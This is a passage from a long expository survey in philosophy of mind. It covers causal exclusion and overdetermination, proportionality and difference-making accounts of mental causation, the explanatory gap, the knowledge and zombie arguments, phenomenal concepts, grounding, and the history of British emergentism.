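Martin Jones proposed a counterexample to the test. Billy and Suzy make up a firing squad. Billy doesn't want to be the only one to shoot the victim, so he fires at the victim only if he sees Suzy fire. Both bullets hit at once. This looks like overdetermination, but if Billy had fired without Suzy, he would have fired into the air, so one of the test's two sentences is false. Bennett can reply that the relevant event is Billy's firing *at the victim*, which makes both sentences true.

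The usual complaint about overdetermination is that it would be too great a coincidence, and this also depends on whether the causes can come apart. White (2018), in *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, gives the example of a baseball that breaks a fragile window. The left half of the ball would have been enough, so the ball and its left half are two sufficient causes. Hardly anyone finds this a remarkable coincidence, because the ball could not have hit the window without its halves. (The metaphysician Trenton Merricks does take such cases seriously, and concludes that there are no baseballs.)

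White also discusses an objection from Sara Bernstein, who thinks the real worry is what the pain contributed, not coincidence. With a firing squad, we could in principle measure the damage that each bullet did. We can similarly trace what the C-fibres did to the cook's muscles, but nobody has said what the pain added. Bennett concedes most of this. She aimed to show that the premises do not exclude the pain as a cause, which does not require a positive account of what it does. She also grants that on her view the mental has no independent causal power, and thinks that anybody who finds this disturbing is really objecting to physicalism.

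### Scarlet and red

For Bennett, the pain and the firing both cause the movement. Yablo argues that the pain is often the better candidate, using the example of a pigeon, Sophie, who pecks only at red things. When she pecks at a scarlet target, the exclusion premise supports scarlet as the cause, since the target's being scarlet was enough for the peck and its being red is a distinct property. But being scarlet seems too specific. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks that "the red colour caused the peck" is at least preferable to "the scarlet colour caused the peck", and that in this case the first is true and the second is false.

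The reasoning uses what Yablo calls screening off. One candidate cause *screens off* another if the effect would still have occurred with the first but without the second. If the target had been red but not scarlet, say crimson, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. If it had been coloured but not red, say green, she would not have pecked, so being coloured does not screen off red. Yablo requires a cause to be *proportional* to its effect, which means that it must screen off any more specific version of itself and that no less specific version may screen it off. Red meets both requirements, whereas scarlet is too specific and being coloured is not specific enough.

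If the cook had been in the same pain through a slightly different pattern of firing, the cook would still have gone to the tap. So the pain screens off the particular pattern, and by Yablo's standard the pain is the better candidate for the cause.

The analogy assumes that pain is to its realizers as red is to scarlet, which the earlier discussion of realization gave some reason to doubt. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that the relation between mind and brain fails three necessary conditions for a relation of this kind. One is that the more specific properties must exclude one another, as scarlet and crimson do, since nothing can be both all over. But Horgan suggested that one brain might realize the same belief in two ways at once.

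Proportionality also seems to favor general causes even when the generality is silly. Sophie would presumably also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. Laura Franklin-Hall pointed out that "the target was red, or one of these other things happened" then screens off "the target was red", and looks like a more proportional cause. Likewise, if any poison would have killed Socrates, it seems wrong by this standard to say that he died of hemlock. Yablo has suggested trading proportionality off against naturalness, so that a natural property such as red is preferred to an artificial list of alternatives. Someone with Kim's views will ask whether pain, with all its possible realizers, is natural enough to be preferred.

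*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a 2024 survey of this literature, raises a difficulty that remains even if these problems can be solved. A firing that is too specific to be *the cause* of the movement is still sufficient for it, and a defender of exclusion can say that a sufficient physical condition makes a distinct mental property irrelevant, whatever we call the cause. The survey also distinguishes philosophers who think a disproportionate causal claim is false from those who think it is a worse explanation or an odd thing to assert. Only the first group can use Sophie to show that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck.

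### Making a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, keep the pigeon but drop the assumption that mental properties are like colours. They define causation as difference-making. F makes a difference to G if and only if both of these conditionals are true:

- If F is present, then G is present.
- If F is absent, then G is absent.

We test each conditional in the situations most similar to the actual one, including some that differ slightly from it. Otherwise the first conditional would be trivially true whenever F and G both occurred.

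For example, a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient who took exactly 150 mg recovers. "At least 150 mg" satisfies both conditionals. "More than 50 mg" fails the first, because patients who take 100 mg do not recover. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because patients who take 200 mg also recover.

For Sophie, red satisfies both conditionals, so it made the difference to her pecking. Scarlet satisfies only the first, so it did not make the difference. If the target had not been scarlet, it might well have been another shade of red, and she would still have pecked.

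List and Menzies, following James Woodward, apply the same test to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech. Andersen's group recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used the average firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of individual firings give the same average rate, so many detailed neural states can realize one intention. If a monkey had not been in its exact neural state, it would probably have been in another state realizing the same intention, and would still have reached. The intention therefore made a difference and the exact neural state did not.

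List and Menzies prove a general result about when this happens. Suppose that M, a mental property, makes a difference to a behaviour B, and that N is the neural property that realizes M on this occasion. N automatically satisfies the first conditional, because the most similar situations with N are also situations with M, and B occurs in all of those. The second conditional requires B to be absent from the most similar situations without N. Where M is absent too, so is B. Where M is still present, another neural state realizes it, and if B occurs in even one of these situations, N fails the conditional. So M causes B and N does not, exactly when M makes a difference to B and B would still occur under some small change in how M is realized. List and Menzies call this causal relation *realization-insensitive*.

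If no such situation exists, M and N both make a difference, and the exclusion premise is false of that case even when we restate it in terms of difference-making. In other cases, only the realizer is a cause. A pigeon trained to peck at crimson and nothing else pecks because the target is crimson, and the target's being red doesn't satisfy the first conditional. (Yablo, describing a similar bird, thinks it would be absurd to say the redness made no causal difference, so the two accounts don't always agree.) Kim treated exclusion as something we can know just by understanding what causation is. If List and Menzies are right, it holds of some systems and not others, and we have to examine a system to find out whether it holds there.

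A lot depends on which situations count as most similar. If the most similar situation without the cook's exact neural state is one in which she never touched the pan, there is no pain and no movement, and the neural state makes a difference after all. List and Menzies say that scientists who study higher-level causes usually require them to survive changes in physical detail. This plausibly describes scientific practice, but Kim could ask why the practice should settle what causes what. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with List and Menzies that Kim relies on a loaded idea of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on whether a property is sensitive to its realization.

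The monkey case also doesn't clearly support a non-reductive view. The intention explains the action better than the exact sequence of firings does, but the average firing rate is a neural property too, and it is just as insensitive to the details. A reductive physicalist can say that the monkey's intention is that pattern of firing rates. To resist this, a non-reductive physicalist needs examples of creatures very unlike monkeys that have the same intention, which is the old argument from multiple realizability.

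### Wiggling the mind and not the brain

Woodward's theory of causation, interventionism, is modelled on experiments. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a manipulation that changes X and affects Y only through X. Researchers who assign a drug by coin toss are trying to achieve this, because the toss affects a patient's health only through the drug.

Interventionism seems to allow mental causes, since if we relieve the cook's pain, the cook stays at the stove. But Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that relieving the pain is not an intervention on it by Woodward's definition. An intervention on the pain may change other causes of the movement only by way of the pain. The neural state P is another cause of the movement, and because the pain supervenes on the brain, nobody can change the pain without changing the brain. So there can be no intervention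 on the pain with respect to the movement, and interventionism rules out the mental causes it was supposed to rescue.

Woodward replied that it makes sense to hold something fixed only if it can stay fixed. For example, nobody would test whether a basketball team's average height affects its results by changing the average while keeping every player's height the same. He amended the definition so that an experimenter need not hold a property's supervenience base fixed. Baumgartner objected that, under the amended definition, no experiment could favour the claim that pain causes the movement over the claim that pain merely accompanies a neural state that causes it. Both claims imply the same result for every possible manipulation.

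Physicalists can accept this. If the brain state necessitates the pain, the pain could not be absent while everything else stayed the same, so it is hard to say what the second theorist is adding. For a property dualist, the two theories describe different possibilities, so Baumgartner's point is much more damaging.

Kim had a more general reply to everyone who appeals to difference-making. He held that causation is production, in which a cause generates its effect, and that this is "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". Someone can accept that the cook would have stayed at the stove without the pain and still ask whether the pain helped make the cook leave. This reply is in some tension with a 1998 passage, quoted in *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?* (Beakley 2002), where Kim says that the exclusion problem needs no "heavy-duty metaphysics" and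 arises from an ordinary understanding of causation.

List and Menzies complain that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whom he follows, explains what production is. If production only means that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not getting pregnant. If it means a transfer of energy, it may exclude too much. Jonathan Schaffer points out that a nerve signal makes a muscle contract by releasing calcium, which removes a molecular block preventing the contraction. The energy comes from the muscle. If removing an obstacle doesn't count as production, then C-fibres don't produce movements either, and Kim's physical cause faces the same problem as the mental one.

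Bennett agrees with List and Menzies's conclusion but doesn't think the dispute over production matters much. Anyone who defines causation by dependence still has to admit that some effects are overdetermined, such as a death by firing squad. So only the relation between pain and C-fibres, and not the definition of causation alone, can show that they are different from two bullets.

### Can a dualist use these replies?

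If the relation between the two causes is what prevents overdetermination, property dualists are worse off than physicalists, since they think that the psychophysical law linking the firing to the pain could have failed. Bennett asks what would have happened if the cook's C-fibres had fired without pain. For a dualist, the most similar world of this kind is one in which the law failed once, in this kitchen, and every physical detail stayed the same, rather than one with the fibres in a dish. By closure, the cook still moves. The second sentence in Bennett's test is therefore true and not vacuous, and Bennett argues that the first is too. So if the pain also causes the movement, the movement is overdetermined, like a death by firing squad. A dualist who accepts closure, as Chalmers does, must then accept either systematic overdetermination or epiphenomenalism.

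Dualists also have trouble appealing to difference-making, which requires that the cook would not have moved without the pain. Barry Loewer has argued that dualists can't say this, because in the most similar world without the pain only the psychophysical law fails, so the cook still moves. In reply, Thomas Kroedel suggested in 2013 that dualists should treat psychophysical laws as harder to break than physical ones. In the most similar world without the pain, a small physical miracle would then prevent the firing, and the cook would not move. White objects that nothing supports this ranking except the dualist's need for it, and that many people find it easier to imagine a zombie than an apple that absorbs a poodle.

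White's own proposal is *metaphysical necessity dualism*, on which the psychophysical laws could not have failed. It starts from the view, also used in Wilson's objection to metaphysical supervenience, that properties have their effects essentially. White sees no reason why these effects should always be physical. Perhaps certain physical properties, suitably arranged, give rise to pain by their very nature. He also borrows an argument from Jessica Wilson. If the fundamental forces are one force at very high energies, as physicists suspect, then none of their laws could hold without the others, and the same may well be true of any psychophysical laws. If White is right, P necessitates M, so Bennett's second sentence is vacuous and the dualist can reject exclusion for the same reason as the physicalist.

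Bennett anticipated a view like this and doubts that it is coherent, since she can't see how two distinct things could be linked in every possible world. If it is coherent, she says, its defenders may use her solution, because that solution depends only on the necessary connection. White answers that a dualist need only say that mental properties are distinct from physical ones and that physical facts can't fully explain them. He also notes that his view still allows minds without bodies, since P can be enough for pain without being required for it.

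This view makes zombies impossible, so it gives up the best-known argument for dualism. White accepts this, and notes that, unlike people who think zombies are possible, he has no trouble knowing that his friends are not zombies. But he must now explain why zombies seem possible, which, as Bennett points out, physicalists already had to do. His position is now close to the kind of physicalism that treats the grounding of pain as a basic fact. The main remaining disagreement is over whether physicalists may treat it that way.

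White tries to meet Bernstein's demand to know what the pain contributes. Drawing on E. J. Lowe, he suggests that it makes the cook's action less of a fluke. The neural route from P to the movement involves a huge number of events that must occur in the right order, and a small disturbance could interrupt it. But if this route had failed, the pain might have led to the same movement by another, so the movement is more secure given the pain than given P alone. White counts this extra stability as a causal power that the brain state lacks. The obvious worry is that the stability has a physical explanation. It comes from the many neural states that would each have sent the cook to the tap, and a neuroscientist could describe all those states and their effects without mentioning how the burn felt.

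## Does the explanatory gap show that experience is not physical?

Three well-known arguments start from the observation that a physical account of the cook's burn seems to leave out how it felt, and conclude that experience is not physical. These arguments are as much a problem for non-reductive physicalists as for identity theorists. Some physicalists reply that a complete physical account would leave nothing out. Others concede that even with such an account we could not see why the burn hurts, but they attribute this to the way we think about pain.

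### Heat and pain

Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) introduced the "explanatory gap" by comparing the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, identities like these hold in every possible world if they hold at all. Yet it seems that either could have been false. Kripke could explain this away for heat, because people who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that feels warm and makes mercury expand. The explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not C-fibre firing.

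Levine draws a weaker conclusion. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules do everything we associate with heat, and before that discovery our idea of heat was only the idea of something that does those things. Identifying pain with C-fibre firing also explains much of what pain does, such as making an injured person pull away. But our idea of pain includes how it feels, and nothing about the firing makes it a better fit for that feeling than for another. Levine thinks that materialism could still be true, but that materialists cannot explain why C-fibre firing feels the way it does.

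An obvious objection is that explanation has to stop somewhere. Physicists do not derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, and few people think this leaves something out. Levine replies that we expect unexplained facts in basic physics, but that only highly organized systems such as brains have experiences, and it would be odd for a basic fact to first appear at that level.

The gap also makes it hard to know which creatures are in pain. Levine imagines aliens that behave just as we do when hurt but have hydraulic nervous systems, in which valves open where our C-fibres would fire. Pain might be only C-fibre firing, or "either C-fibres firing or valves opening", and no evidence seems to favour one over the other. If we knew why C-fibre firing hurts, we would know which of its features an alien must share to feel pain. This uncertainty creates a difficulty for Putnam's argument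 from multiple realizability, which assumes that octopuses feel pain.

Chalmers gives a more general version:

1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

Structure means arrangement in space and time, and function means causal role. Gertler, in *Dualism*, gives the example of lukewarm water, which takes the shape of its glass, while an ice cube does not. We no longer wonder why they differ once we know how the molecules attract one another and how temperature affects the bonds between them. Chalmers's version of the argument does not depend on C-fibres. A better neuroscience would find more structure and function, so if he is right, it would leave the same question open.

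### Mary and the zombies

Frank Jackson's knowledge argument, from 1982, is about a neuroscientist called Mary, who knows everything physical there is to know about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. (There was a real scientist in a similar position. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian who studied vision, had no cones in his retina and saw no colours.) Jackson's argument is that before her release:

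1. There is no physical fact that Mary has yet to learn.
2. There is some fact that she has yet to learn.
3. So some facts are not physical.

The conceivability argument uses zombies. Let P be the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about the universe, and Q any truth about experience, such as that the cook is in pain.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
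3. If it is metaphysically possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

In this argument, a situation is conceivable if even ideal reasoning alone could not rule it out. The third premise is the least controversial, since most materialists accept it. Russellian monists think the argument overlooks their position, because P may describe only what matter does and not what it is. The argument needs only duplicates whose experiences differ from ours, not zombies. For example, ripe tomatoes might look to them the way cucumbers look to us.

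All three arguments move from a limit on what we can explain, deduce or rule out to a claim about what exists:

| Argument | What the physical facts seem to leave open | Step to a claim about nature |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | Why C-fibre firing hurts | What physical accounts cannot explain is not physical |
| Knowledge | What it is like to see red | A truth that nobody could deduce from the physical truths is a further fact |
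| Conceivability | Whether a physical duplicate of the cook feels anything | What is conceivable is possible |

A physicalist therefore has to deny either that the physical facts leave these things open or that it matters if they do.

### Does Mary learn a fact?

David Lewis thought that Mary learns no new fact. On his view, knowing what it is like to see red is a set of abilities, such as recognizing, remembering and imagining the colour. Someone who has read everything about bicycles and then learns to ride one also gains an ability without learning a new fact. If this is right, the second premise of Jackson's argument is false.

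Mary does gain these abilities, but she may gain more. She also seems to learn what other people were experiencing while she was in her room, and she could be right or wrong about that, as she could about any other fact. Jackson made this point in 1986. He later gave up the knowledge argument, partly because it had led him to the view that qualia have no physical effects. If qualia did nothing to cause Mary's delight at seeing red, it is hard to see why her delight should be evidence of them. Chalmers cites a 2003 paper by Jackson as an example of the attempt to explain why we mistakenly believe in the gap.

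Physicalists who deny the gap often compare consciousness with life. Daniel Dennett suggests that a vitalist, someone who thought living things needed a non-physical principle, might have insisted that a "hard problem" of life remained after biologists had explained growth and reproduction. Chalmers thinks the comparison fails. He answers that vitalists doubted that matter could grow or reproduce by physical means alone, so once biologists showed how it could, there was nothing else to explain. In the case of consciousness, we want an explanation of experience in addition to what the brain does.

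Mandik and Weisberg, in *Type-Q Materialism*, argue that it is too early to say what nobody could deduce from P, the complete physical description of the world. A particle-by-particle description would be useless to us without a theory to organize it, and we do not yet have an adequate theory of the brain. Broad thought that nobody could deduce the behaviour of silver from facts about its parts, and later chemistry proved him wrong. Chalmers replies that silver differs from experience because its behaviour is all there is to explain. But Mandik and Weisberg, following W. V. Quine, think that any concept can change in response to new evidence, including the concept of an experience. They report that many undergraduates don't find the hard problem obvious and have to learn that there is one.

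Mandik and Weisberg also suggest how the concept might change. Suppose someone slams doors and snarls "I'm not mad!", and later realizes that they were angry all along. We would naturally say that the anger became conscious when the person became conscious of it. If so, a conscious state may just be one that its owner is conscious of being in, which we could perhaps explain functionally. This is a reason not to treat the present gap as permanent, but it does not yet explain why the burn hurts. A critic can say that the new concept is about something else, and Mandik and Weisberg have to persuade us that our old concept never clearly included anything more.

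### Old facts in a new way

According to Chalmers, most materialists accept that there is an explanatory gap. Many of them say that zombies are conceivable but impossible, as water without H2O is. Water is H2O, even though people knew about water long before they knew about hydrogen and oxygen and could not have discovered its composition by thinking about the word "water". Perhaps pain is a neural state in the same way, and Mary, on seeing red, learns an old fact under a new description.

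Chalmers finds two differences between identifying water with H2O and identifying pain with a brain state. First, if Mary knew all the physical truths, she could work out from her room which substance falls as rain and fills the lakes, and so conclude that water is H2O, but she could not work out in the same way which brain state is pain. Second, the identity of pain with a brain state would be a basic principle that does not follow from anything else. Elsewhere in science, we call such principles laws of nature, and they link distinct properties.

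The other difference is in what we are imagining. Someone who imagines that water is not H2O is imagining a possible world where another clear liquid, which philosophers call XYZ, fills the lakes. The only mistake is to call that liquid water. If zombies worked the same way, there would be a possible world whose inhabitants we wrongly describe as feeling nothing. Kripke's point about pain makes this hard to believe, since we cannot separate a feeling from how it seems.

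Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker dispute the first difference. They argue that even the truths about water do not follow from microphysics by reasoning alone, so pain is no exception. Chalmers and Jackson replied that they do follow, even if nobody can state an exact definition of water. David Papineau thinks, with some justification, that identities never need explaining. If Cicero is Tully, it makes no sense to ask why Cicero is always in the same place as Tully. Papineau (2011) attributes the apparent gap entirely to an intuition that dualism is true. On this view, someone who fully believed that pain was C-fibre firing would no longer ask why the two go together. But we still need a reason to believe the identity, and we need to know why this intuition is so much harder to give up than any intuition about water.

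### Thinking about pain with pain

To answer that question, many physicalists appeal to *phenomenal concepts*, the concepts we use to think about what an experience is like. The cook uses one in thinking "it felt like *that*". Brian Loar compared them to the concept of a type of cactus held by someone who can recognize it as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist could have a different concept of the same plant. But we recognize the cactus by its appearance, which is a further property of it, whereas Loar held that an experience presents itself directly.

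On Papineau's version, a phenomenal concept works like quotation marks. It has the form "that state: ___", and the experience itself fills the blank. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) defends a view of this kind, on which the cook's present pain is literally part of the thought about it. The thought picks out the pain directly, without describing it as a neural state or as a state with certain causes, so no amount of information about neurons would let anyone deduce that the cook feels like this. Zombies would be conceivable, and there would seem to be a gap, even if pain were a physical state. Balog thinks this undermines the principles that lead from a gap in knowledge to a gap in nature. Anti-physicalists hold that these principles can be known by reflection alone, so the principles fail if we can conceive of a purely physical world where people still face the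 gap.

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) argues that no version of this strategy can work. Let C be whatever feature of our thinking is supposed to explain the gap, described without assuming that anybody has experiences. We can then ask whether a physical duplicate of us that lacks C is conceivable.

- If it is conceivable, physics does not explain why we have C. There is now a gap between physics and C, just like the one between physics and pain.
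- If it is not conceivable, any zombie we conceive of must have C too. But zombies do not know what we know about experience, so C cannot explain what we know.

Chalmers supports the claim about what zombies know by imagining Zombie Mary leaving her own black-and-white room. She could sort red things from green ones, and perhaps think "I am in this state now". But she has no experiences, so she could not learn what it is like to see red.

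One answer is that Mary learns no more than her zombie twin does, perhaps only something like what time it is, which a person could know every objective fact and still not know. Chalmers objects that this kind of ignorance depends on a person's point of view. If I know all the objective facts, I may still not know that I am Mary, but I cannot fail to know that Mary is Mary. But anyone who has never seen red could know all the physical facts and still not know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato.

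A physicalist could also say that zombies know more than Chalmers allows. Balog suggested in 1999 that when a zombie says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states, so the zombie is right. In reply, Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing. One says that they are conscious only in a functional sense, and the other insists that there is more to it. In our world the second speaker would be right, but in theirs the first seems to be right. Chalmers grants that we may be able to conceive of creatures who lack experience but have something else that they know equally well. But he thinks that zombies as we ordinarily conceive of them have much poorer inner lives than we do.

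Murillo-Lara thinks the comparison with zombies is unfair because zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our epistemic situation requires having all our psychological attributes, zombies could never share it, and we can learn nothing about C from the fact that they don't.

Balog (2012) accepts much of Chalmers's argument. She agrees that C explains what Mary learns only if we describe C in terms of experience, and that physics cannot explain C under that description. But physics can explain C when we describe it as one neural state containing another, and a physicalist thinks both descriptions refer to the same fact. On this view, the gap between physics and C is another instance of the original gap and has the same explanation.

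Chalmers had already objected that this makes the strategy useless, because anyone who doubts that a gap in explanation is compatible with physicalism will have the same doubt about the new gap. Balog replies that Chalmers is no better off, because he has to assume that such gaps show a difference in nature, which is the principle in dispute. She concludes that there is a stalemate and that we should choose between the two views by their overall simplicity and explanatory power, including how well they account for mental causation.

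A stalemate is better for physicalists than for their opponents, because the three arguments were supposed to refute physicalism and Balog only needs to show that they don't. But an account of phenomenal concepts gives us no reason to think that pain is physical. Physicalists need a separate argument for that, usually one from causal closure.

### Gaps in chemistry

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, agrees that there is a gap between brain states and pain but denies that it is special. He thinks there is also a gap between two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom and the water molecule they form. Some metaphysicians, known as nihilists, believe that atoms never compose anything. They agree that the three atoms exist and are bonded in the usual way, but deny that there is a fourth thing, the molecule. Their view may be false, but it is not contradictory, and no microscope could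 refute it, because the atoms would look the same whether or not they composed a molecule.

Even if the atoms do compose something, we still need to know what properties it has. The usual assumption that a whole's mass is the sum of its parts' masses is not a truth of logic, and it fails in special relativity. Schaffer describes a coherent though silly theory on which wholes exist but have no mass, location or effects. To get from the atoms to the molecule, we therefore need principles about when things compose a whole and which properties the whole inherits.

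Schaffer calls these principles of grounding, and thinks they work as laws of nature do in causal explanation. A law connects a rock's striking a window with the window's breaking. In the same way, one principle connects the atoms with the molecule, and another connects the brain state with the pain. For example, he imagines that exactly three C-fibres determine a pain, that each fires with an intensity from 0 to 5, and that the pain's intensity is the sum. If the fibres fire at 1, 1 and 5, the pain's intensity is 7 out of 15. Anyone who knew this principle could calculate the pain's intensity from the firings, as a chemist calculates the mass of a molecule from the masses of its atoms.

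Schaffer also uses the comparison against the conceivability argument. We can conceive of a "dead world", which has all our particles but in which nothing composes anything, so there are no organisms. By the same reasoning, this would show that life is not physical. Schaffer thinks both arguments use "possible" in two senses. Zombies and dead worlds are possible in the sense that we can describe them without contradiction. But physicalism rules out only their metaphysical possibility, which for Schaffer means possibility given the actual principles of grounding. Mary also could not deduce from her physics that there are societies. To know what other people experience when they see red, she needs both the concept of that experience and the principle linking it to their brains.

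The comparison is less convincing when we ask what each imagined world lacks. In the dead world, particles still move about in the shape of a koala, and together they eat, climb and reproduce. It is not obvious that anything important is missing, and some would say that we have only refused to count the particles as one thing. The zombie world lacks all feeling, and we know from our own case that feeling exists. *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?* (2019) develops an objection of this sort, arguing that consciousness has a further gap that koalas do not. The cases also differ because one principle of composition could cover koalas, molecules and planets, while the principle for pain has to mention pain. Schaffer says that the cases differ in many ways, and claims only that neither connection is transparent.

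*Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (Blog of the APA, 2018) holds that if anything explains why physical facts ground experiences, it is truths about the essence of consciousness. It argues that an explanatory gap remains and expresses pessimism about how much the notion of grounding can contribute to the mind-body problem.

One could also doubt that Schaffer's position is a form of physicalism, since its basic principles mention experience. He replies that a principle is not one of the things that do the grounding, just as a law of nature is not an extra cause. But in a passage that Pautz quotes in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, he allows readers to call the view dualism or emergentism, provided they recognize that "the mental is not fundamental but rather grounded in the physical". Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*,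 adds that grounding explains the correlation between brain states and pain better than a dualist's basic laws could. Zombies are metaphysically impossible on his view because he defines metaphysical possibility by the grounding principles, but a dualist could define a kind of possibility by the psychophysical laws and get the same result. Their real disagreement is about whether pain is a basic ingredient of the world.

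### What functional realization leaves out

Functional realization works best as a reply to the explanatory gap for mental states that we can define by what they do. If wanting cold water is just being in the state that sends a cook to the tap, then even a zombie cook would want it.

Levine shows why the same approach does not work for pain. Block imagined the population of China organized to satisfy a complete functional description of someone in pain. It seems possible that the nation as a whole would feel nothing. Some functionalists therefore proposed that functional organization makes a creature conscious, while its physical make-up determines what its experiences are like. Levine points out that this proposal brings back the original question of why a particular physical state should feel the way it does. It also threatens multiple realizability, because if the feeling depends on the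 material, an octopus and a human might never feel the same pain.

Non-reductive physicalists also can't use Papineau's reply that identities need no explanation, because they deny that pain is identical with any physical property. They have to say why one property guarantees a distinct one. If pain were a subset of the firing's causal powers, that would explain why the firing guarantees pain, but not why having those powers hurts. If the connection is a basic principle of grounding, they face the same questions as Schaffer. The non-reductive view therefore handles the explanatory gap somewhat worse than identity theory does, although it handles octopuses and silicon creatures better. Its defenders can still appeal to phenomenal concepts, since Chalmers's opponents need only hold that physical facts necessitate experiences.

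Kim thought that functional reduction was the only way to find a place for the mind in a physical world, and in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) he concluded that physicalism was not quite true. He thought he could account for beliefs and desires, and also for the similarities and differences between qualia, since being able to tell red from green shows up in behaviour. But two drivers who saw red and green the opposite way round would still stop at the same lights, so this account leaves out the way red looks or a burn feels in itself. Kim's exclusion argument implies that these intrinsic qualities have no physical effects. He considered them a small enough exception for physicalism to be nearly true, but they are the part of the mind that the hard problem is about, and a property dualist who thinks that experience has no effects could agree with almost everything Kim says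 about them.

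## What is new in an emergent mind?

Kim thought the way a burn feels was part of the little that physicalism could not accommodate. Emergentists find it less surprising, because they hold that matter organized in certain complex ways acquires properties that the laws governing its parts do not account for. The first philosophers to develop this idea in detail were thinking of chemistry and biology at least as much as pain.

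### The smell of ammonia

In 1843 John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes can act together. When two forces push on a particle, the result is the sum of what each would have done alone, calculated by the parallelogram rule. Mill called such effects, and the laws that cover them, *homopathic*. By contrast, sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid react to give salt and water, which is not the sum of what each does alone. Mill called these effects and their laws *heteropathic*. He thought that living things obey heteropathic laws as well as the ordinary physical ones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he thought it conceivable that psychology would reduce to physiology. George Henry Lewes gave the word "emergent" its philosophical sense in 1875.

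Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, argues that predicting how a whole will behave always requires knowing both how its parts behave separately and the law by which their separate behaviour combines. That law never follows from the separate behaviour alone. For example, two taps may each fill a tank at a known rate, yet together deliver less than the sum of those rates because they draw on the same pipe.

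In mechanics, one simple law of combination covers every case, so someone who has never seen a clock can work out from its design how it will run. In chemistry, the properties of silver chloride depend entirely on silver, chlorine and their arrangement, but as far as Broad knew, no general law would let a chemist calculate those properties, so they could be discovered only by studying samples of the compound. Broad called the law linking the compound's composition to its properties *trans-ordinal*, because it connects one order of things, such as atoms, with the properties of the next order up. *Intra-ordinal* laws connect properties within a single order.

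To show that the difficulty was not just limited intelligence, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel needs a sample of silver chloride to find out how it behaves. If chemistry is instead mechanistic, so that everything about compounds follows from their parts and general laws, he could deduce that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, is a gas and dissolves easily in water. He could also predict the changes that ammonia causes in the mucous membrane and the olfactory nerves. But he could not know that these changes come with a smell, let alone with ammonia's particular smell, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

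The archangel is in much the same position as Mary in her black-and-white room, and Broad described him 57 years before Jackson described her. Broad called the laws linking microscopic events to smells, colours and warmth *trans-physical*, and thought that these at least must be emergent. He was less sure about other apparently emergent laws, such as those governing how animals breathe. Breathing is a kind of movement, so our failure to deduce it might only reflect bad mathematics or ignorance of the microscopic structure. He did not think this could explain our failure to deduce the smell of ammonia.

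### What chemistry took away

In 1927, two years after Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bond. In an influential 1992 paper, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that this kind of work ended British emergentism. If quantum mechanics explains why atoms bond and why compounds behave as they do, then silver chloride needs no law of its own, and the emergentists lose their best examples. He thought emergentism was coherent and contained no philosophical mistake, but that science had shown it to be false.

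This history is doubtful. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to the view. In 1926 the entomologist W. M. Wheeler listed quantum theory among the sciences that were coming to recognize emergence, and in 1933 Niels Bohr wrote that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact. On Hilbert and Sartenaer's account, philosophical objections ended the movement. Critics complained that nothing could both depend on its parts and be independent of them, and that emergentists declared their own subject inexplicable, as when Samuel Alexander asked investigators to accept new qualities with "natural piety".

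One criticism of Broad that Hilbert and Sartenaer endorse seems unfair. Critics objected that we learn the laws of motion from experience too, so the need for observation is not special to chemistry. But Broad himself says that nobody could deduce the law for combining forces from the forces taken singly. He contrasts a single law of combination, which we learn once and can apply to any machine, with a separate law for each chemical compound.

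Few philosophers now think that silver chloride is emergent, and this weakens the case for emergent minds. Basic laws linking brains to experiences would be no surprise if every level of nature had its own basic laws, but without such laws in chemistry they look like an isolated exception. Quantum chemistry showed that Broad's archangel could deduce everything about ammonia that Broad had said he could if chemistry was mechanistic, but it did nothing to predict ammonia's smell. McLaughlin wrote in 1997 that mental properties are not emergent if they "admit of functional analysis", which leaves emergence open to anyone who thinks that the feeling of a burn cannot be analysed that way.

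### Undeducible truths and new powers

Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, complains of a "bewildering variety" of modern accounts of emergence, many of them incompatible. Debates about the mind rely mostly on two pairs of definitions.

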